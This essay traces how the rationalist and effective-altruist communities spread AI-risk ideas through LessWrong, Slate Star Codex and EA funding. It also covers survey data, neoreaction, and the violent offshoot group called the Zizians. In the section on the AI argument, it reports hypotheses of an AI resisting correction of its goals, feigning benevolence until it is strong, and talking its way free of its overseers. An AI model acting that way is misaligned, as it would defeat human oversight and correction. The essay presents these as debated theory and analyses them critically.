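# How rationalist and effective-altruist communities spread concern about AI risk, and the radical groups that split from them

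## The two communities and the idea they spread

The rationalist community and effective altruism are overlapping movements, both with a strong presence in the San Francisco Bay Area. At first only a few writers held the idea that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, but after 2009 the two movements spread it to thousands of readers, donors and researchers. A small number of people in or near the movements later formed closed groups with extreme beliefs. Six people died violently in events connected with one of these groups, which outsiders call the Zizians.

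### The two movements

The rationalist community grew around LessWrong, a forum that the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in February 2009, and around related blogs. Its members try to reason better using probability theory and psychological research on bias. They use "rationality" to mean both believing what is true and acting in ways that achieve one's goals. The founding texts are the Sequences, essays that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009. The community is also close-knit offline, especially in the Bay Area, where many members share houses and some date each other.

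Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money and careers do the most good. It took its name in 2011 and owes much to the philosophers Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Effective altruists give to global health charities, work on the welfare of farmed animals, and try to reduce existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential. Advanced AI is one of those risks, and it is the main concern that effective altruists share with rationalists.

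In a LessWrong discussion, *Why should EA care about rationality (and vice-versa)?*, one contributor sums up the difference by saying that rationalists ask how to think clearly and effective altruists ask how to do as much good as possible. The two communities also criticise each other. *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality*, an essay from May 2025, lists complaints from both sides. Effective altruists are accused of taking key ideas such as existential risk from odd parts of the internet while looking down on the people they got them from, and of caring too much about respectability. Rationalists are accused of preferring ideas to results and tolerating repulsive opinions and behaviour. The essayist started reading LessWrong in the summer of 2011 and remembers it as one of the best places to discuss EA's ideas before EA had a name.

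Most people who identify with one movement do not identify with the other. A quarter of respondents to LessWrong's 2024 survey called themselves effective altruists, according to *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality*, and 7% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey had learned about EA through LessWrong. Ten years earlier the latter share was above 30%, so the forum mattered most to EA in its first years. Both surveys rely on volunteers, who are probably keener than the average reader. The overlap also varies by place, from very little in some cities to a good deal in the Bay Area.

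Nobody keeps a membership list, so people disagree about who belongs. People who share some of the interests but not the label call themselves "rationalist-adjacent" or "EA-adjacent". Others, who left because they found the community dogmatic, go by "post-rationalist". Two outside critics, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, group rationalists and effective altruists with transhumanists and several other schools of thought under the acronym TESCREAL. A broad definition makes the community answerable for almost anyone who has worried about AI and done harm, while a narrow one lets it disown people who lived in its houses and came to its events. Ozy Brennan is a rationalist, but *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) still counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs as the community's own, some of which seem to have hurt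 no one.

### The argument about AI

The idea is older than either movement. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described a runaway growth of machine intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" for the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human understanding and transforms the world. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about the goals such a machine might have. Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, that it should be treated as a global danger. By 2010 these ideas formed a chain of four steps.

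**Machines may come to improve themselves.** Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines. It can therefore build a better machine, which can build a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes his argument at length.

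Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe two opposing pressures on how fast an AI could improve itself. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding more, but the easiest ones are found first. If every round of improvement brings half the gain of the round before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain, whereas if every round brings more than the last, the total grows faster and faster. They favour the view that improvement would be fast, mainly because they think software is what holds AI back. By the time someone writes the right program, there may be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. They also point out that humans are merely the first species able to build a technological civilisation, and that there is no reason to think evolution stopped near the upper limit of intelligence.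 Yudkowsky debated the question of pace at length with the economist Robin Hanson, in exchanges collected as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for a sudden take-off.

**AI systems may become superintelligent.** *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. The scientific community does not qualify either, because it is not integrated enough to be a single intellect that someone could talk to. Speed alone may not be enough. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight, and concludes that the stronger kind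 of superhuman mind would differ from ours in more than speed.

**AI systems may hold goals that are not ours.** On this view, intelligence is the capacity to reach goals and does not determine what those goals are. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence that aims only to make as many paperclips as possible, and turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky and colleagues attribute the danger to indifference and dismiss the robot rebellion as science fiction. A powerful system may have other uses for the energy and materials that people need to live. Programmers cannot simply write down what people value, because human values are extremely complicated and much of that complexity is hidden from introspection. Researchers now use the term "alignment" for the task of making AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend.

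**It may then be impossible to correct them.** One reason concerns motive. Suppose programmers want to replace a system's top goal, X, with Y. A system pursuing Y would bring about less of X, so a rational system that still has goal X will resist the change. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill. They add that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was strong enough to stop pretending, which would make testing it beforehand much less reassuring.

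The other half concerns power. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that set them free. Vinge argues that building strict rules into the machine would not solve the problem either, because rules tight enough to be safe would make it less able than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour those rivals.

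If a superintelligence would protect a bad goal against change, it would also protect a good one, so everything depends on which goal the first superintelligence starts with. This explains much of why people find the argument compelling. Bostrom writes that "our entire future may hinge on how we solve these problems." A reader who accepts all four steps of the argument can easily conclude that a few people can now do the most important work in history, and that almost nobody is doing it.

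Each step in this argument is conditional, though, and the argument fails if any step does. Some of its proponents raised doubts themselves. Vinge allowed that the singularity might never come, perhaps because individual neurons do far more computing than most researchers assumed. Otherwise, he expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, a period that has not yet ended. Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that they could not be confident of human-level AI within a few decades, and based their case on the size of the stakes. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig argue in their AI textbook that some problems may be too hard to compute quickly, however intelligent the system, which would limit self-improvement. Bostrom's argument about resisting correction applies only to a system with a definite, clearly identified top goal, and he notes that human beings may not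 have one.

People who accept the argument have drawn opposite practical conclusions from it. The abstract of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In 2003 Bostrom also favoured building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because he thought it could help humanity survive other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce and wanted research on "Friendly AI", whose benevolent motives would stay stable as it improved itself. By 2023 Yudkowsky had the same central worry but was calling in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and wanted governments to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. He proposed that states enforce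 the halt by agreement and did not invite individuals to act on their own.

### Organisations and dates

A handful of institutions turn up again and again in this history.

- **The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)**, in Berkeley, researches how to make advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky founded it as the Singularity Institute.
- **The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)** teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. It split off from the Singularity Institute in 2012.
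- **The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)** was Bostrom's research group at Oxford University. It sponsored Overcoming Bias, the blog on which most of the Sequences first appeared.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Yudkowsky and Hanson begin writing on Overcoming Bias |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky launches LessWrong |
| 2010 | A LessWrong user posts the thought experiment later called Roko's basilisk |
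| 2011 | Effective altruism gets its name |
| 2012 | CFAR becomes a separate organisation |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute takes the name MIRI |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence* |
| 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major EA donor, goes bankrupt |
| 2023 | Yudkowsky calls for a worldwide halt to large training runs |
| 2024 | FHI closes |
| 2025 | The Zizians become widely known; a security scare involves the protest group Stop AI |
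| 2026 | An attack takes place at the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI |

### What counts as an offshoot

Journalists and critics often speak of "offshoots" of the rationalist community, and the word covers three relations that are worth keeping apart.

A group is an offshoot in the strict sense only if people who met through the community set it up as their own household or organisation, with its own doctrine. The Zizians fit this description, although the people concerned reject the name and deny being a group. Leverage Research, an independent research organisation whose staff lived together and worked on a theory of psychology, also fits, but more loosely, because it was an employer with many separate teams, and other rationalists came to regard it with suspicion.

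Some groups form within the community without splitting from it. Their members gather around a person or a workplace and develop habits and beliefs that outsiders would find strange, but still attend the same events as everyone else. One example is Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp led by Brent Dill. Another is the people who went through psychological crises around MIRI and CFAR without belonging to a separate sect.

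Someone may take up ideas from the writing of the community or an offshoot without joining either. Brennan's example is Maximilian Snyder, who is accused of murdering the main witness in a case against several Zizians. Brennan reports that before the arrest, Snyder seems to have had little contact with Ziz LaSota, the blogger the Zizians are named after, beyond reading the blog.

How a person was connected to a group limits what their case can show about the causes of violence. People in a closed household may take on beliefs while isolated, short of sleep and under pressure from housemates, and an observer can rarely separate the effects of each. Snyder appears to have read the material alone, without that group pressure, so Brennan treats his case as evidence that the beliefs themselves can lead to violence. That inference rests on one case and depends on the accusation against Snyder being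 true and on his having had no contact with the group. A great many people have also read similar material without hurting anyone.

Brennan interviewed ten people associated with various groups, some of them Brennan's former partners or personal acquaintances. These relationships gave Brennan access that few journalists get, but also less distance from the subject. Brennan calls the account of the Zizians speculative because the group has no former members to interview.

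People's ties to these communities also change. LaSota read and commented on LessWrong before there were any Zizians, and a reader may later attend a workshop, move into a shared house and end up in a group with its own rules. People are therefore best classified by their closest recorded tie at the time of the events, because a tie formed later or dropped years before explains much less.

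## LessWrong: how a forum about bias became a route into AI risk

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in reasoning written mainly by Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky seeded the new site with his posts from the blog, and others could also post there from 5 March 2009, according to *Timeline of the rationality community*. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

Yudkowsky asked LessWrong users not to discuss the singularity or human-level AI until the end of April 2009, so that the site could first become established as a forum about reasoning. But he also hoped that better reasoning would bring people to his cause. The economist James Miller, who had donated to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, wrote in 2017 that LessWrong existed partly to persuade people to make well-considered charitable donations, and that Yudkowsky correctly expected some of that money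 to go to the institute.

### How the Sequences lead to AI

The Sequences are hundreds of short essays under headings such as "How to Actually Change Your Mind", "The Quantum Physics Sequence" and "The Metaethics Sequence". Many are about everyday mistakes, such as looking for evidence for the side you already favour. Clever people can be more prone to this because they are better at arguing. To correct such mistakes, Yudkowsky recommends probability theory, especially Bayes' theorem, the rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

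One of Yudkowsky's examples is a screening test for breast cancer. One woman in a hundred has the disease. The test is positive for 80% of the women who have it and for 9.6% of those who do not. Out of 10,000 women, 80 of the 100 with cancer test positive, but so do about 950 of the 9,900 without it. A woman with a positive result has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but Yudkowsky reports that most doctors guess 70% to 80%. A reader who gets used to such calculations may ask how likely a strange claim about AI is, when other people would dismiss it because it sounds odd.

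One chain of essays, written between November 2007 and January 2009, starts with a mistake in biology and ends with superintelligence.

"The Tragedy of Group Selectionism" is about biologists who believed, before the 1960s, that predators would evolve to have fewer young when prey was scarce, because a population that ate all its prey would starve. But within any group, animals that breed freely leave more descendants than animals that hold back, so genes for restraint die out unless whole groups perish and new ones replace them very quickly. The biologist Michael Wade later tried to produce restraint in a laboratory by repeatedly selecting insect populations that stayed small. The adults began eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than breeding less. Yudkowsky argues that the earlier biologists had thought of a solution they found attractive and assumed that natural selection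 would produce it.

"Thou Art Godshatter" describes how evolution, which selects strongly and only for the spread of genes, produced people with many other goals. They want sugar, friendship and music, and they use contraception.

In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Yudkowsky imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies, without understanding why the user wants it. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from its centre. The building explodes and the blast throws her body clear. The user could add that she must be alive, and then unhurt, but each addition leaves another loophole. To close them all, the user would have to write down everything people value.

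Finally, in "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky argues that giving a machine most human values is not enough. A machine with every human value except a dislike of boredom, for example, might fill the future with one excellent experience repeated over and over.

Readers who have followed the chain this far will tend to see the claim that "a truly intelligent machine would surely be kind" as a repeat of the biologists' mistake. This makes the chain persuasive, but it also makes it easy to dismiss people who disagree for good reasons as merely biased. The researcher Matthew Barnett challenged part of the argument on LessWrong in 2023, saying that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes much as an ordinary person would, which is far more than the Outcome Pump can do. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a capable system to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about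 them.

Sheon Han describes discovering the rationalist blogs in 2015 in *Rat Traps* (2024). Han began with "How to Actually Change Your Mind" and found something "occultic" in essays that used the language of science. Han then followed several related blogs but never went to a meetup or joined the forum. On rereading the Sequences years later, Han was much less impressed, and complained that Yudkowsky still invents friends who ask convenient questions and still reasons at length with little evidence. Han also thinks rationalist writers cite one another and a few favourite books too much, and that the community is turning into a fandom.

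### How newcomers arrived

Many people first encountered Yudkowsky through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction he published in instalments from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. In the story, Harry has been raised by a scientist and tests the laws of magic by experiment. The story teaches ideas from the Sequences, and Yudkowsky directed its readers to LessWrong. It also teaches "heroic responsibility". Harry tells his friend Hermione that reporting a problem to a teacher does not end her duty, because she is still responsible for the outcome if the teacher fails. This rule is demanding even when the problem is a school bully, and it has no obvious limit for someone who believes that AI may soon kill everybody.

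In the 2013 LessWrong survey, 400 of 1,636 respondents, about a quarter, said they had found the site through the story. More than half had read everything published so far. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the forum's most popular writers, ran the surveys in those years. In his *2012 Survey Results*, he reported that 8.4% of respondents had never heard of the Sequences before taking the survey. He recommended the essays to them as the work of "the same guy who wrote Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality", evidently assuming they knew the novel.

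Alexander started a blog, Slate Star Codex, in February 2013. He wrote about medicine, psychiatry and politics as well as AI, so he reached people who would never have opened a forum about superintelligence. His essay "Meditations on Moloch" describes how competition can push everyone into an outcome that nobody wants, as when each fishing boat takes a little more until the fish are gone. It then presents superintelligence as something that could either complete this process or end it. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the blog essential reading among "the people inventing the future". The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic* treats LessWrong and Slate Star Codex as parts of one project, which taught people to think better in the belief that clear thinkers could save the world.

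The blog's readership soon looked larger than the forum's. About 5,500 people took Alexander's reader survey in 2017, when about 300 took LessWrong's. *ACX Survey Results 2025*, from the blog's successor, Astral Codex Ten, reports 5,975 participants. The gap in survey responses exaggerates the difference in readership, because the blog emails its survey to every subscriber, while LessWrong's users have to come across theirs.

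Some readers then met in person. In the 2024 LessWrong survey, 35% of respondents had been to a meetup, 16% went regularly, and 6.7% had been to a full workshop of the kind that CFAR runs. Alexander's blog has its own network of meetups, and Sam Kriss reported in *Harper's Magazine* in 2026 that its readers meet regularly in about two hundred cities.

Nobody has good figures on how many people live in group houses. In 2013, 27.5% of survey respondents lived with roommates, and in 2024 19% did, but both figures include people in ordinary shared flats. The 2024 survey also covered work and relationships. Of 268 people, 34 had found a job or an employee through LessWrong, and 24 of 267 had been in a relationship with someone they met through it. So most users only read and comment. For the minority who live, work and date within the community, leaving it can mean losing a home, a job or a partner.

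### Decline, revival and the Alignment Forum

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI stopped maintaining LessWrong around 2012, and its best writers moved to their own blogs. By 2016 the forum was "basically dead", according to Lightcone Infrastructure, the Berkeley non-profit that now runs it. A new team rebuilt the software and in 2018 opened the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical work.

The Alignment Forum gave readers a way to become researchers. Before it existed, newcomers depended on conversations with a few people, mostly around MIRI and the researcher Paul Christiano. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, learning the field from public material in 2017 was either impossible or took more than 200 hours, but by 2020 it took 20 to 30. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in 2020 that the forum had improved the teaching material "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

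AI also brought readers back. Lightcone's earlier fundraising appeal, *the lightcone is nothing without its people*, reports that the site grew four to five times on most measures between 2017 and 2024, with about 20 million additional visitors. Traffic peaked in 2023, which the appeal attributes to the launch of ChatGPT, Yudkowsky's *Time* article and his essay "List of Lethalities", which gives reasons to expect AI to kill everyone.

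The spike faded, but 2025 was busier still. Lightcone Infrastructure reports almost twice as many users as in previous years and about 65% more visits and page views. New submissions more than tripled, but this is a poor measure of interest because many were AI-generated text that broke the site's rules. Chatbots also send the site hundreds or thousands of visitors a day. The only figures for 2026 are outside estimates. The traffic-measurement company Similarweb (2026) ranked the site 38,129th in the world in January and 33,916th by April, a modest rise.

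### What the surveys can and cannot tell

LessWrong has surveyed its users since 2009, but participation has varied widely: 166 people took part that year, 3,083 in 2016, 61 in 2020, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. The organisers ran another survey from December 2025 to January 2026, but LessWrong's *Surveys* page still listed no results for it in June 2026, so the 2024 results are the latest published. The 2013 survey is a useful comparison because Yudkowsky was still writing the novel that year.

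| | 2013 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,636 | 279 |
| Found the site through the fan fiction | 24.4% | 21.9% |
| Had read all or nearly all of the Sequences | 25.6% | 41.1% |
| Work or study in AI | 2.9% | 15.4% |
| Median forecast for the singularity | 2089 | 2040 |
| Mean age | 27.4 | 32 |
| Students | 40.4% | 18.9% |
| Men who are not transgender | 85.6% | 80.6% |
| Live in the United States | 54.7% | 49.3% |

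The 2013 percentages are based on everyone who took the survey, and the 2024 percentages only on those who answered the question, so small differences mean little. But the median forecast date for the singularity moved almost half a century closer in eleven years. The 2024 figure comes from only 201 answers, though.

When LessWrong's 2013 survey asked about global catastrophes, more respondents picked an engineered pandemic (22.8%) or environmental collapse (15.3%) than unfriendly AI (14.2%). But their donations favored AI. They averaged $307 a year per respondent to MIRI and CFAR combined, and about $6 to other groups working on existential risk. At least three-quarters of respondents gave nothing to MIRI or CFAR, so a few large donors must account for most of that $307. By 2024, almost a quarter of respondents considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, and another 29%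 said they "sorta" did.

Keen users are over-represented here too. In 2024, 27% of respondents had written a post that the moderators tagged for the front page, a share so high that the organiser called it an obvious selection effect. The rise in the number who had read the Sequences may have the same cause. The question about referrals also doesn't show why people worry about AI. Someone can find LessWrong through a Harry Potter story and then be persuaded by something else, or not be persuaded at all. But the fan fiction still seems to bring people in. Of 42 respondents who had joined within the past year, eight came through it, nearly ten years after the last chapter, and nine came through Alexander's blog.

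### How the ideas left the forum

Technology founders took an interest early. Peter Thiel, Elon Musk, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin have given money to institutions associated with the rationalists or supported rationalists in other ways. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI, helped DeepMind to get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman is right, Yudkowsky helped to start the race to build superintelligence even though he wanted to prevent a dangerous one.

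Rationalist terms such as "updating" and "Bayesian" are also all over Silicon Valley, according to Han, who thinks an attentive reader of the blogs could have watched the group that became Anthropic come together. Lightcone Infrastructure claimed, while asking for donations, that ideas from LessWrong have heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of five leading AI companies. Such influence is hard to measure. Matt Clifford, who helped to organise the British government's AI safety summit, was struck by how closely the risks people wanted to discuss in China resembled those in a LessWrong post, but said he did not know how much of the resemblance was causal.

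In April 2025 Alexander, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop. Lightcone built the website, which had more than 9 million views by the end of the year. The US vice president read the scenario, and Lightcone guesses that articles and videos about it reached around 100 million people.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, make the case to general readers. They begin by explaining how companies make AI systems. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will end up pursuing. Yudkowsky and Soares also reuse the evolutionary argument from the Sequences, that natural selection gave people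 a taste for energy-rich food, and people invented sweeteners with no calories. They want an international treaty to stop the race and put large collections of AI chips under supervision.

The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the actor Stephen Fry endorsed it. Some of the most detailed criticism came from people who also take AI risk seriously. William MacAskill and Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, both objected that the argument depends on a sudden jump in capability that the book does little to defend. If AI improves in smaller steps, developers may be able to find and correct mistakes in weaker systems before a stronger one can do much harm. MacAskill also found the comparison with evolution weak, because developers can study a system and change its training, which natural selection could never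 do.

### Open debate and neoreaction

LessWrong users prided themselves on debating any idea on its merits. They made a few exceptions for ideas they thought were dangerous just to know, such as Roko's basilisk, which Yudkowsky banned from discussion for five years. Racist and anti-democratic ideas were allowed, and some people who held them joined the debates.

Neoreaction is a movement against democracy and equality. Its best-known writer is the programmer Curtis Yarvin, who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. He believes in natural racial hierarchies and wants to restore feudalism. Yarvin was blogging before LessWrong existed, so the forum did not create the movement, but LessWrong's discussions of eugenics and evolutionary psychology attracted some neoreactionaries. Michael Anissimov, a LessWrong participant who had been the Singularity Institute's media director, founded a neoreactionary blog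 called More Right. In the journal *Third Text* in 2019, Ana Teixeira Pinto described More Right and the basilisk as parts of a new form of fascist ideology.

Few users adopted the label. In the 2016 survey, 28 of 3,060 respondents (0.9%) called themselves neoreactionaries. In the 2013 survey, which offered a longer list of political positions, 40 of 1,636 (2.4%) chose "reactionary". Three people chose it in 2024, far fewer than chose liberal, libertarian or social democrat.

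But people can be drawn to a movement's ideas without adopting its label. The 2013 survey asked for opinions of "human biodiversity", a phrase its users generally apply to inborn differences between populations, including races. The 1,305 people who answered rated it 2.7 on average, on a scale from 1 (not at all favourable) to 5 (very favourable), while feminism averaged 3.8. So the 0.9% is good evidence that neoreaction never took over the forum, but much weaker evidence of how many users were open to its ideas about race.

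Yudkowsky strongly rejected neoreaction, and Alexander rebutted it at length. In 2013 Alexander published a long, sympathetic summary of neoreactionary thought so that nobody could accuse him of attacking a caricature. Later that year he published "The Anti-Reactionary FAQ", which checked the movement's claims against history. Neoreactionaries held that traditional monarchies were more stable and orderly than democracies. Alexander answered with the record of civil wars and disputed successions under kings, and with evidence that modern societies had in many ways become safer. Journalists later used his essays to explain neoreaction to the public, so his rebuttal also gave the movement publicity.

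In June 2020, Alexander deleted Slate Star Codex because, he said, a *New York Times* reporter intended to publish his full name. Within days, more than six thousand people, including Steven Pinker and Peter Singer, signed a petition supporting him. The following month, Gideon Lewis-Kraus argued in the *New Yorker* article *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media* that rationalists had given "safe harbor" to some egregious ideas, including scientific racism and neoreaction. He saw their willingness to debate monstrous people politely as part of their self-image. He also described how investors such as Balaji Srinivasan turned Alexander into "a mascot and a martyr" in their own quarrel with the press.

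Rationalists reply, as Lewis-Kraus also reports, that forbidding a vile idea makes it more glamorous and that refuting it openly is safer. Alexander's FAQ is the best example of this policy. But this defense doesn't address the harm that hosting the debate can do. A forum that treats racial hierarchy as an open question can drive away the people it demeans, and it gives the idea's advocates a respectful audience before the idea has been refuted. Han blames open membership, which lets the worst part of a readership come to represent all of it.

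The economist David Friedman, one sympathiser who did not feel attacked, called the piece "reasonably fair" in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy* and thought most of its criticism fell on Silicon Valley's overreaction. The *Times* article itself, published in February 2021 after Alexander had made his name public, caused far more anger. In *A grand anticlimax*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained that the article, unlike *The New Yorker*'s, never quoted Alexander for more than a few words at a time. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* counted nine writers, including Alexander, against the *Times* and three on its side.

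The *Times* had also obtained emails from 2013, when the news site TechCrunch published an article on links between neoreactionaries, rationalists and Silicon Valley. The investor Srinivasan wrote to the neoreactionary Yarvin that they could not let that kind of story gain traction. Boing Boing's *silicon valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021) describes the exchange as a private proposal to set neoreactionaries on reporters, and criticises the *Times* for burying it in a profile of Alexander. The emails that Boing Boing quotes do not show that Alexander or LessWrong's organisers had any part in the idea.

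## How effective altruism turned towards AI

Many people first read the argument about AI risk on LessWrong, but much of the money and most of the organised career advice came from effective altruism. Its founders originally focused on helping the world's poorest people as cheaply as possible.

### From poverty to AI

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, started GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities do the most good per dollar. Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can in Oxford two years later. Its members promise to give away at least a tenth of their income, and the 64 people who joined in the first year pledged a total of $21 million. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started a careers service in February 2011. They first called it High Impact Careers, then renamed it 80,000 Hours, after the rough number of hours in a working life.

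These people had no good name for themselves. On 13 October 2011 MacAskill complained to colleagues that the current term was "do-gooder" and that "it sucks", according to *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*. In December, 17 people voted on a name for the charity that would house both Oxford organisations. They chose "Centre for Effective Altruism" from a shortlist that would also have allowed "Hardcore Utilitarian Alliance". Timelines' *Timeline of effective altruism* lists MacAskill, Ord and Nick Beckstead among those who helped choose the movement's name. Other labels, such as "smart giving" and "optimal philanthropy", stayed in use for a while, but the community had settled on "effective altruism" by February 2013, according to an update to *A Name for a Movement?*.

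Effective altruists can move from malaria to AI without changing their values if they revise their estimate of where money does the most good. The movement's name does not refer to poverty.

In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length argument about AI risk. Readers who would have ignored a blog could now get the argument from an Oxford philosopher and a university press. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, began funding AI safety in 2015, and 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. The timing suggests the book helped turn effective altruists towards AI, but many of them had come from LessWrong and already knew the argument.

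Open Philanthropy grew out of the poverty work. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) describes three tests for choosing a cause: how many individuals the problem affects and how deeply, how little other donors spend on it, and how much difference more money could make.

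AI did well on the first two tests. If the argument is right, the problem affects everyone. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that only a few dozen people worked on it full time in 2017. The third test is harder to apply. Researchers can measure the lead in children's blood before and after a grant, but they can't measure whether a grant has made an unprecedented catastrophe less likely. Coefficient Giving admits that formal cost-effectiveness analysis is less useful for such goals, and that it relies more on intermediate goals and on comparing grants by judgement. That judgement led it to give $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then a non-profit, which went on to lead the AI race that many of Coefficient Giving's other grantees want to slow down.

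80,000 Hours went furthest, announcing in March 2025 that it would put its new effort into helping people "work on safely navigating the transition to a world with AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most of the mental work that people can. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives two main reasons: AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, and governments have not yet settled the laws and norms that will govern it. 80,000 Hours kept its old articles online and its non-AI jobs on the job board, but said it would do little or no research into careers in other causes. It called the decision a bet that might not succeed.

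Some effective altruists thought this was a bad bet. One reader of the announcement warned that if AI stalls, 80,000 Hours could lose credibility that it took a decade to earn. A self-described young newcomer wrote in *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* that the change might be justified, but objected that the organisation had consulted too little. The original announcement called AGI "by 2030" plausible. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade", and it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030.

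### The expected-value argument

People who move from bed nets to AI often justify the change by calculating expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose a donor has $1 billion, and every $5,000 spent on bed nets, which protect sleeping children from mosquitoes that carry malaria, saves one life. The donor can then save 200,000 lives. The $5,000 figure is close to GiveWell's estimates for its best charities.

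Suppose the same money, spent on AI safety, would cut the probability of human extinction by one in a million, say from 5% to 4.9999%. The expected number of lives saved is that cut multiplied by the number of people whose lives depend on avoiding extinction. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, that is 8,000 lives, and the donor should buy bed nets.

Bostrom counts future people too. In a 2013 article he imagined a billion people at a time living on Earth for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes ten thousand trillion people. Cutting existential risk by one in a million would then save 10 billion expected lives, 50,000 times as many as the bed nets save. Bostrom concluded that even a cut of one millionth of one percentage point would be worth more than a hundred million lives.

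| People who count | Expected lives saved by a one-in-a-million cut | Better use of $1 billion | Cut needed to match bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (alive today) | 8,000 | Bed nets, by 25 to 1 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 100 billion | 100,000 | Bed nets, by 2 to 1 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 10^16 (Bostrom's figure) | 10 billion | AI safety, by 50,000 to 1 | 1 in 50 billion |

The population figure therefore settles the comparison before any claim about AI is made. Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist philosopher, objects to counting these people at all. On this arithmetic, the worst thing about an AI catastrophe would be that trillions of people were never born, and Torres fears that longtermists will neglect or harm living people for their sake. Brennan replies in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that most people already care about those who do not exist yet. For example, much of the harm from climate change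 will fall on future people, and few think that is a reason to ignore it. But this example concerns people who will exist anyway and may suffer. It does not show that failing to create someone is a loss, and almost all of the 10^16 people counted may never be created.

The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned the figure on different grounds. Suppose that humanity faces a one-in-six risk of extinction this century and in every century after it. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect to last only about five more. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, that is roughly 65 billion future people. The one-in-a-million cut is now worth about 65,000 future lives, a third of the number the bed nets save. Believing that the world is very dangerous can therefore weaken the case for spending money to reduce the danger, because saving humanity once achieves little if something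 else will soon destroy it.

Longtermists typically answer that the present is unusually dangerous, and that the risk will fall once people learn to control AI and other new technologies. They do not need to be sure of this, because even if Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, the AI work still saves 10 million expected lives.

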